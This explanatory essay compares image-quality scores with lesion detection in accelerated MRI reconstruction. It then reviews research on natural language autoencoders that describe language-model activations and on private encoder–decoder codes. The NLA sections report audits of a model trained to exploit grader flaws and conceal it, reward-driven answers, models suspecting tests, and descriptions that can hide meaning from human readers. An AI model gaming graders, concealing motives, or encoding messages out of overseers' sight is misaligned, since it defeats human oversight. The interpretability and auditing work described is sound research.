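An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, line by line, rather than pixels. Low frequencies describe broad shapes, and high frequencies describe edges and fine detail. A computer uses a Fourier transform to convert the full set, called k-space, into a picture. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, explain that hardware limits how fast a scanner can collect these lines. The main way to shorten a scan is therefore to collect fewer lines. At an acceleration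 factor of 4, the scanner collects a quarter of them.

If the software puts zeros in the gaps, the picture is blurred and shows overlapping ghost images. Older methods reduce this damage by combining the signals of several receiver coils, or by assuming medical images are compressible. A network learns from thousands of full scans what usually belongs in the gaps. Many networks also copy the measured lines back into the result so it agrees with the data.

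To test a method, researchers take a full scan, delete some of its lines, rebuild the image and compare it with the original. Most studies report SSIM and PSNR, according to the review *Advancing MRI Reconstruction* (2025).

### What a missing lesion does to the score

Suppose an image has 320 by 320 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels is brighter than its surroundings by 0.2. A network reproduces everything else perfectly but replaces the lesion with healthy tissue. The error is

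$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{100\times0.2^2}{320\times320}=\frac{4}{102{,}400}\approx0.00004$$

This gives a PSNR of 44 dB, which would seem excellent. For comparison, *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on knee scans at fourfold acceleration, and the best averaged 34.4 dB.

Erasing the lesion from an image that already has the errors of that best method lowers its PSNR by about 0.4 dB. The method's scores have a standard deviation of 2.8 dB, so nobody would notice the drop in a single score.

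Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, give a general formula for this drop:

$$|\Delta\mathrm{PSNR}|=10\log_{10}\big(1+f(r-1)\big)$$

Here *f* is the share of the image that the lesion occupies, and *r* is the error inside the lesion divided by the error elsewhere. In the knee example, *f* is about 1/1,000 and *r* is about 110. Mai and colleagues consider a stroke 5.8 mm across, with the score averaged over the whole brain. In that case *f* is less than 1/10,000, so an *r* of 100 changes the PSNR by only 0.03 dB. This calculation shows that erasing a lesion can barely change the score, but it doesn't show how often networks erase one.

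### The fastMRI challenge

Muckley and colleagues organised a public contest in 2020 with data from 7,299 brain scans. They held back the full data for 894 scans and received 19 submissions from eight groups. The contest had three tracks: fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and fourfold acceleration on scanners from other manufacturers. SSIM determined the top three submissions in each track. Six radiologists, who did not know which team had made each image, then ranked these submissions by how well they showed disease in 18 cases, using the full scans as a reference.

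In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best rating from the radiologists. In two tracks, the radiologists reversed the SSIM order of second and third place, but there the two submissions differed in SSIM by no more than 0.002, and the radiologists often disagreed with each other.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) was a poor guide to whether an image was good enough. The winner's average SSIM was 0.964 at fourfold acceleration and 0.952 at eightfold, yet several radiologists said that none of the eightfold images would be acceptable. Another team lost about 0.3 in SSIM because it made the air around the head almost black, although the brightness of that air has no clinical importance.

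The radiologists also noticed invented structures. One image contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third had a false vessel or fold in the brain's surface. In some cases, a network had turned an abnormality into a normal-looking structure. These images had high SSIM scores.

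Missing structures had already been a problem in the 2019 contest, which used knee scans. Muckley and colleagues recall that every submission at eightfold acceleration began to miss signs of disease. According to *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020), even the lowest-ranked of these had an SSIM of 0.874. Radiologists in both contests saw only the top-scoring submissions, so neither contest tested whether a method with a low SSIM would have shown disease better.

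In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019, published in PNAS in 2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues showed that almost invisible disturbances can cause severe errors in the images that networks rebuild. Muckley and colleagues consider some of these disturbances unrealistic, but *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) reports a similar effect with disturbances about as strong as the thermal noise in every MRI scan. When aimed at regions with diagnosed disease, these disturbances sometimes altered features that matter for the diagnosis. However, ordinary noise is random and would rarely form such a pattern.

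### Image scores compared with lesion detection

A more direct test is to ask people to find a lesion. Herman, Roca and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks*, added a small, faint disk to the centre of some brain images before deleting measurements. Four people then chose which of two rebuilt images contained the disk, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each person judged 200 pairs for every setting.

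| Undersampling | SSIM | Disk found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 94.5% |
| 2x | 0.901 | 92.8% |
| 3x | 0.910 | 79.9% |
| 4x | 0.825 | 77.6% |
| 5x | 0.805 | 67.6% |

Going from 2x to 3x acceleration slightly improved the SSIM, but people missed the disk almost three times as often. The SSIM fell sharply only at 4x, where detection was about the same as at 3x. A developer looking for the fastest scan before quality drops would therefore choose 3x based on SSIM but 2x based on detection. The observers were not radiologists and knew where to look. Unlike many newer networks, this one did not copy the measured data back into its output.

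*Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction* (2022) describes a similar mismatch for an older technique that does not use a neural network. Adding constraints on the image greatly improved SSIM and pixel error, but in preliminary tests people did not get much better at detecting a small signal.

Lyu and colleagues used a classifier instead of human observers, training it on full knee scans to recognise abnormalities. They then gave it rebuilt scans and counted how often its classification changed. The table lists results for the meniscus (a pad of cartilage in the knee) at fourfold acceleration and for other cartilage at twelvefold. "Zero-filled" means no network filled the gaps.

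| Method | PSNR, 4x | Meniscus verdicts changed, 4x | PSNR, 12x | Cartilage verdicts changed, 12x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filled | 28.6 dB | 6.1% | 24.6 dB | 19.4% |
| Score-Diffusion | 32.7 dB | 10.2% | 26.1 dB | 15.3% |
| ELF-Diff | 32.6 dB | 9.2% | 28.1 dB | 13.3% |
| UNet-image-SENSE | 32.8 dB | 10.2% | 29.8 dB | 13.3% |
| DC-UNet | 33.3 dB | 8.2% | 29.9 dB | 12.2% |
| SENSE-VarNet | 34.2 dB | 9.2% | 30.7 dB | 10.2% |
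| SA-RDM-DC (their own) | 34.3 dB | 5.1% | 30.7 dB | 11.2% |
| MoDL | 34.4 dB | 11.2% | 30.9 dB | 10.2% |

For the meniscus at fourfold acceleration, the method with the best PSNR changed the most verdicts, and six of the seven networks changed more verdicts than the zero-filled images did. For cartilage at twelvefold acceleration, ranking the methods by PSNR gives almost the same order as ranking them by fewest changed verdicts. PSNR also varies more there, by 6.3 dB across the eight methods, while the seven networks at fourfold acceleration are within 1.8 dB of each other.

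The meniscus result is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 98 scans, in which case the best and worst methods would differ by only six scans. A changed classification is also not necessarily a mistake, because the classifier may have been wrong about the full scan.

Lyu and colleagues' method predicts its error for each slice, and these predictions correlate with the true average error at 0.96 to 0.99. But the predictor learned from pixel errors, so a slice with a low predicted error could still be missing a small lesion.

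Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner (2025), in *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods*, compared seven ways of outlining bones, cartilage or menisci in accelerated knee scans and found no correlation between PSNR, a measure of reconstruction fidelity, and the accuracy of the outlines. In an earlier contest on this task, the winner had the lowest reconstruction fidelity of all submissions. Its developers had trained the last stage only to produce good outlines, so the intermediate image could differ from the full scan.

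Few researchers make such comparisons. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both an image score and a reader's assessment of the same data. None reported a rank correlation between pixel scores and radiologists' diagnostic ratings for networks. There may be more than 18, because they categorized the studies by titles, abstracts and index terms.

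### Detail never measured and detail removed

A lesion may be missing from a reconstructed scan because the scanner didn't take enough measurements to show it, or because the network removed it even though the data contained it. More measurements would fix the first problem, and a better network could fix the second.

Skipping measurements can make different images indistinguishable. Suppose an image is a strip of four pixels, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. A full scan would measure four frequencies, but the scanner measures only two, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* and *a* − *b* + *c* − *d*. A spot of brightness 1 gives the values 1 and 1 whether it is at *a* or *c*, so the data don't reveal its position. If the software fills in the missing frequencies with zeros, half the spot appears in each place. A network trained mostly on spots at *a* will put the whole spot there. If the spot was really at *c*, the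 network has removed a real structure and added a false one, yet its image matches both measurements exactly. Real scanners have several coils, which resolve some of this ambiguity.

Researchers often check whether a rebuilt image agrees with the measured data. Mai and colleagues point out that this check cannot detect an error like the misplaced spot, because changes confined to the unmeasured part of the image do not affect the result. Faster scans leave a larger part of the image unmeasured.

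Researchers can check whether partial data are enough to tell if a lesion is present by looking for other images that fit the same measurements. In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) altered regions of rebuilt knee scans where a lesion might be, making them look as different as possible to a detection network while keeping the measured values fixed. A second detector that examined three such versions of each scan found more of the lesions radiologists had marked on the full scans than it found in the original reconstructions, without a loss of precision. If one version shows a lesion and another doesn't, the measurements alone cannot show whether the lesion is real, and the patient may need a longer scan.

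*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) describes a way to find errors in the part of a rebuilt image that the measurements determine. It compares this part with a stable estimate computed directly from the measurements, so it requires no full scan. Any difference comes from the reconstruction method, not from missing data. However, separating this part from the rest of the image requires the raw measurements, and Mai and colleagues note that commercial scanners do not export them.

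Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, tested the second cause by inserting features of ten connected pixels into knee images. They first confirmed that more than 99% of the features still altered the data after sampling. They then tried 11 random features in each image and kept the one the network reproduced worst. At fourfold acceleration, a standard network lost this feature in 89% of images.

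They retrained the network with extra weight on such features, using the same sampling. The share of these features that was lost fell to 3%, so the data had contained enough information to recover most of them. PSNR fell slightly, from 31.85 to 31.78 dB, so a developer comparing the two networks by PSNR would have slightly preferred the original, which erased more of the features.

The retrained network had also learned to expect features of this kind, which look different from real lesions. A radiologist who examined real abnormalities in the rebuilt scans saw only slight improvements. Calivá and colleagues conclude that lost measurements only partly explain why features go missing.

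### When readers accept accelerated scans

Image scores track quality when the differences are large. Herman and colleagues' observers did much worse at 5x than at 2x, as the SSIM would suggest, and the fastMRI radiologists usually preferred the submission with the highest SSIM. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025), which evaluated a commercial product, reported an average SSIM of 0.959, and readers had noted artefacts in the few images with low scores. A low score can therefore help identify a bad scan, but a small lesion may still be lost in a scan that scores well.

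Several reader studies have found moderately accelerated scans about as useful as standard ones. In *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols*, four radiologists examined standard, twofold and fourfold accelerated scans of 88 patients at one hospital. They detected 98% to 100% of tears in the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder joint, at twofold acceleration and 95% to 98% at fourfold. They found every case of bone marrow swelling at both speeds.

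*Feasibility of an accelerated 2D-multi-contrast knee MRI protocol using deep-learning image reconstruction* compared accelerated and standard scans of 60 people. Three radiologists rated the accelerated images slightly higher in overall quality and were about equally confident in their diagnoses with both types. Agreement within and between readers ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 for damage to the knee's internal structures and from 0.58 to 0.98 for cartilage defects, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

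Calivá and colleagues cite a retrospective study by Recht and colleagues suggesting that knee scans accelerated up to fourfold were interchangeable with standard ones. They add that small, clinically relevant features still led to differing opinions in that study.

Mai and colleagues describe a comparison of two-minute and ten-minute brain scan protocols in 66 emergency and hospital patients. Two radiologists reached the same main diagnosis with both protocols in 65 cases. In the other, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, so the network may not have been responsible. With only 66 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 8%.

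The acceptable speed also depends on what the scan is for. In another study that Mai and colleagues review, 65 of 69 brain scans were good enough for possible screening at acceleration factors of up to 14, but a full diagnosis required a slower scan. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026), evaluators who do not know the method or the acceleration judge whether each image would support a definitive diagnosis, only screening for major lesions, or neither.

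## Text explanations of a model's internal state, scored by reconstruction

Researchers can check a fast MRI scan against a full one, but they have no such reference for the meaning of a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to interpret them. One model describes an activation in English, a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and the score is the difference between the rebuilt activation and the original.

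### How the two models learn

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with the language model they want to study, the target model, and make two further copies of it. The first copy becomes the encoder, which they call the activation verbalizer, and the second becomes the decoder, the activation reconstructor. Each round of training works as follows:

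1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word).
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description of at most a few hundred tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the activation or the text, and outputs a list of numbers.
4. A program compares the two lists and adjusts both copies to bring them closer.

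The quantity to minimise is the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and AR(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. They report the result as FVE, with the average activation as the baseline.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which samples several descriptions of the same activation and makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

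A fresh copy of the target model has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense when given one, so it needs supervised training before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and wrote short summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

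The warm start is also the main reason the descriptions are in English. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. A penalty now also discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its initial style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation.

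Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the reconstructor had learned the swap. The reconstruction error would be the same as with the correct words, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong every time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that any consistent relabelling leaves the error unchanged, and concludes that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the text.

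### Evidence that the descriptions contain real information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores improved with training in all five settings, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the target model's behaviour would change to match. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version of the description. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, a technique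 called steering. About half the time, the model ended the second line on "mouse" or "house".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference increased odd answers more than steering in a random direction did. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

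Auditors at Anthropic have also used NLAs to find problems before a model's release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the question. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

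A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade AI models, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover this motive. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and without the model's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation. This matters for anyone who treats the text as a readout of one internal state, though an auditor who only wants to find the motive may not care.

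### False details and true themes

The descriptions also contain many confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or details. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens as well. They therefore advise reading for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

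The reconstructor helps somewhat to separate true claims from false ones. Deleting single true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although training should gradually replace false claims with true ones if true claims help reconstruction more. The quality of the writing declined during training.

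### Starting from deliberately false descriptions

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026) tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on the warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote.

In the mildest experiment, every summary included the added sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 12% of training. A fixed sentence takes up space in a description of limited length but does not help distinguish one activation from another. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 of 780 training steps.

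False claims can survive the same pressure because they may vary with the activation. In the main experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to identify the important features of each snippet, then write something related but entirely false. For a text about Latin American textile art, Claude placed the craft's origin in Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim against its text, with partial credit. They call a claim that is true of the text "plausible" because nobody knows the truth about the model's inner workings.

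| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE, rebuilding from Claude's own text | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reconstruction from the false summaries was much worse at first, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap. At the end of training, 99.3% of the claims made by the system that started from false summaries were still implausible. The two systems' FVE differed by 0.02, although the normal system made about 11 times as many plausible claims. Training also made the normal system less truthful, lowering its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

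Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that the few true parts of a description may be enough for a decent reconstruction. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph, which deals with the last token, matters far more for reconstruction than the others. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA using only that final paragraph of Claude's normal summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

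Alternatively, the false claims may be informative because they are wrong in a consistent way. If textile workshops regularly lead to claims about fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn to infer a textile workshop from a claim about a fishing village.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) supports the first explanation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor whose input was only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. Their target model was Qwen3-8B, so the number is not directly comparable, but it suggests that a few words of local context can account for most of a typical score.

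The experiment covers one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Claims from larger NLAs are more often true. Zhang and Turner report that for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either system in the table.

### Usefulness and confabulation rise together

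Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, followed the descriptions through training to see which properties change as reconstruction improves. A language model from outside the NLA judged three of these properties. For usefulness, it answered questions from the description alone. For confabulation, it compared each claim with the source text. For writing quality, it saw only the description and listed unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

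In one example, the source text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. This is confabulation because the names are wrong, and it is also a writing defect because they contradict each other.

Lek and colleagues combined the two problems in an index:

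$$I=\frac12\left(\frac{R}{R_0}+\frac{D}{D_0}\right)$$

*R* is the share of claims that the source contradicts or does not support, *D* is the number of writing defects per description, and the zeros mark their values after the warm start. The index starts at 1. As Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, the index rose along with the FVE, with a correlation of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Each correlation compares stages of a single training run, and any two quantities that both grow during training will correlate strongly. The correlations therefore do not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more confabulation.

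The descriptions also came to contain more useful information. The hardest test of usefulness used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answered a question about one text, such as "Who lent the book?", first from that text's description and then from the other's. After the warm start, the right answer was typically about two to three times as probable with the matching description as with the other. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio had risen to between three and eleven.

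The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models show the same combination. The judge used their descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates and was right at least 96% of the time, yet 76% to 93% of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported or false.

The rising index conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's finding that the rate of false claims stayed flat. In the runs by Lek and colleagues, the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, from a starting level of around 70% or higher. Writing defects probably about doubled, so they account for most of the rise in the index, and Anthropic also found that the writing got worse. The remaining difference may come from the models or the judges, since Anthropic studied larger Claude models and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the claims.

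### A description that reconstruction cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also found a kind of true information for which the reconstruction score gives no credit. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The reconstructor has to answer with a single direction of length 1. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible expected error is

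$$2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

A description such as "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left cancel, so μ is zero and the error stays at 2. If the reconstructor outputs "right", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. A description such as "right or up" also rules out two of the four directions, but the two that remain are closer together, so the error is lower.

| Description | Directions that remain | Lowest expected error |
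|---|---|---|
| None | right, left, up, down | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | right, left | 2 |
| "Right or up" | right, up | 0.59 |

Both descriptions contain exactly one bit of information, but only the second earns a reward, because the score depends on the average of the remaining possibilities and not on their spread.

The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0). Training shrinks it to (0.71, 0) and adds noise, producing, say, (0.4, 0.4). Without a description, right and up are equally likely, and the best estimate is about (0.26, 0.26), with a squared error of 0.62. The description "horizontal" excludes up, so the best estimate becomes (0.51, 0) and the error falls to 0.24. The verbalizer's reward sums such errors over many noise levels. In the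 four-direction example, the reward for "horizontal" is about one bit higher than for an empty description, which matches the information it conveys.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on the same three models. In the table, "behaviour" measures how well the description predicts whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target model | Training | Classification | Behaviour | Unsupported or false claims | Writing defects |
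|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on every model and was about as useful overall, but most of its claims were still unsupported or false. The four-direction argument doesn't really explain the improvement. It shows why standard training can overlook useful information, but Flow-NLA's descriptions were no more useful, only wrong less often. Lek and colleagues point out that their reward also favours descriptions that predict the activation over ones that are true to the source, so it could still reward a false claim.

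### More training and lower audit scores

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether longer training helps with the tasks that auditors care about. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and scored the descriptions along the way. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, some kept rising, some stayed flat, and two fell, although the reconstruction reward was still improving. One of the falling scores measured whether a description mentioned a plausible technique when the model solved a mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning. The other measured whether the description revealed when a passage of old prose was written.

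They suggest that the descriptions lost this information because it contributes little to reconstruction. A description has limited space, and quoting the context may lower the error more than naming a method of calculation would. An optimal code for a signal with a large and a small part leaves out the small part for the same reason.

The flat scores may have a different cause. One of them measured whether a description revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and it stayed flat despite longer training and every improvement that Bazzani and Mossing tried. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint.

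To reduce false claims, the researchers added a second reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and several possible continuations, then scored each description's accuracy from 1 to 9. Using this reward only for 50 extra training steps at the end substantially raised the share of correct claims. The one clear drawback was that descriptions became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had artificially added to the model's activations.

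Penalizing false claims throughout training worked less well, because the verbalizer learned to be vague. One source text announced a Korean language programme's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago. The NLA with the long-term penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation" at an unnamed university. This is accurate, but a reader learns less from it than from a correct specific claim. Even applying the penalty for a short time made descriptions slightly vaguer.

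### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score doesn't test whether an explanation is true, which is a more basic problem than wrong details. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The word list identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part explains what the activation does. Replacing that explanation with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

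Researchers can test an explanation by changing the model's internal state. In an earlier study that Šekrst and Geld use as their standard, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer would not have changed this way if the feature had not played the role they attributed to it.

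In the steering experiments, editing a word in the description changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out states that affect behaviour, but they deny that this confirms the whole description. In the experiment with even numbers, the state might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and steering would have the same effect in each case. They also point out that Anthropic's deletion test covered only claims about the input text, so no one has shown that the reconstructor can distinguish true from false claims about the model's reasoning.

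Denamganaï tested a similar distinction with conversations between users and chatbots. A language model read the NLA's description and had to choose the true account of a conversation from several candidates. A score of 0% means the description helped no more than one from a different conversation, and 100% means the reader always ranked the true account first. When the false candidates described other conversations, readers of the Qwen2.5-7B descriptions, including automated ones that compared activations, scored 58% to 74%. When the false candidates differed from the true one in only one or two details, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the language model scored 12% with the Qwen2.5-7B descriptions and about 25% with the Gemma-3-12B descriptions. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

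People can tell what a conversation was about without an NLA, so Denamganaï also asked whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which the conversation doesn't settle. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations could detect this, so the information was there. But the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little from them.

### The reply from usefulness

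Defenders of NLAs can answer that an auditor doesn't need every sentence of a description to be true. A description is useful if it leads to the right suspicion and the auditor can then check it, as with the faulty Russian training data. The experiment with the altered Haiku model and another result from Bazzani and Mossing both support this view. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions revealed information that the model could represent but did not report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader might not have needed the NLA.

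*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the same doubt about earlier methods of describing activations. On some standard tests, a model that saw only the input text matched or beat the descriptions, so those tests could not show whether the methods revealed anything about the target model beyond the text it had read.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLAs help predict a model's ordinary behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's response. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Agents that could also consult an NLA predicted no better than agents with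 only the conversation. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but presented one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that actually changed the behaviour.

The two kinds of test differ in what the agent had to find. In the audit of the altered Haiku model, it had to discover a theme that researchers had trained into the model, and a few mentions of grading flaws could be enough. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, it had to find the cause of one specific response. Their null result also held with other AI agents and different settings, so poor prompting is unlikely to explain it. NLAs therefore seem better at suggesting what to investigate than at explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

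This limitation affects the cases where auditors most want to use the explanations. Anthropic reports that explanations showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this measure of suspicion usually rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from suspecting a test, or made the test problems more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way whether or not the model believed it was being tested, and the researchers cannot observe that belief directly.

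*Train the Model, Not the Reader* addresses the difficulty by training the target model so that a separate probe can confirm chosen content. Šekrst and Geld propose a check that needs no change to the target model. An auditor would edit the explanatory part of a description and rebuild the activation from the edited text. If the reconstruction barely changes, the score never supported that part, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld also propose that auditors report the rate of false claims about the source text alongside the FVE, as a minimum estimate of how often claims about the model's reasoning are wrong.

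## Private codes between an encoder and its decoder

A wrong word in an NLA description can serve the reconstructor as well as a right one if the encoder and reconstructor have learned to use it together. Such wording is a private code that only the jointly trained reconstructor can use, whatever it means to other readers.

A code can start by accident. Suppose an encoder writes "harbour" slightly more often for texts about tax law than for other texts. The decoder learns this pattern because using it lowers the reconstruction error. Writing "harbour" for tax law texts then improves the encoder's score, so training makes the word more frequent there, and the decoder relies on it more. The training doesn't check what a person would understand by "harbour". A correct word has an advantage only at the start, because both models begin with some knowledge of English.

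### Photographs hidden in maps

A well-known early case involved pictures. CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into maps, without matched pairs to learn from. One network, *F*, turns photographs into maps, and another, *G*, turns maps into photographs. Two more networks learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes *F* and *G* towards realistic results. But a realistic map of the wrong town would pass that test, so training also uses a cycle-consistency loss:

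$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert+\lVert F(G(y))-y\rVert$$

The loss is averaged over photographs *x* and maps *y*, and it is low when converting a picture to the other kind and back gives nearly the same picture. In effect, *F* and *G* form an autoencoder whose code is a map. The hope is that *G* can recover the photograph only if *F* draws the right streets and buildings.

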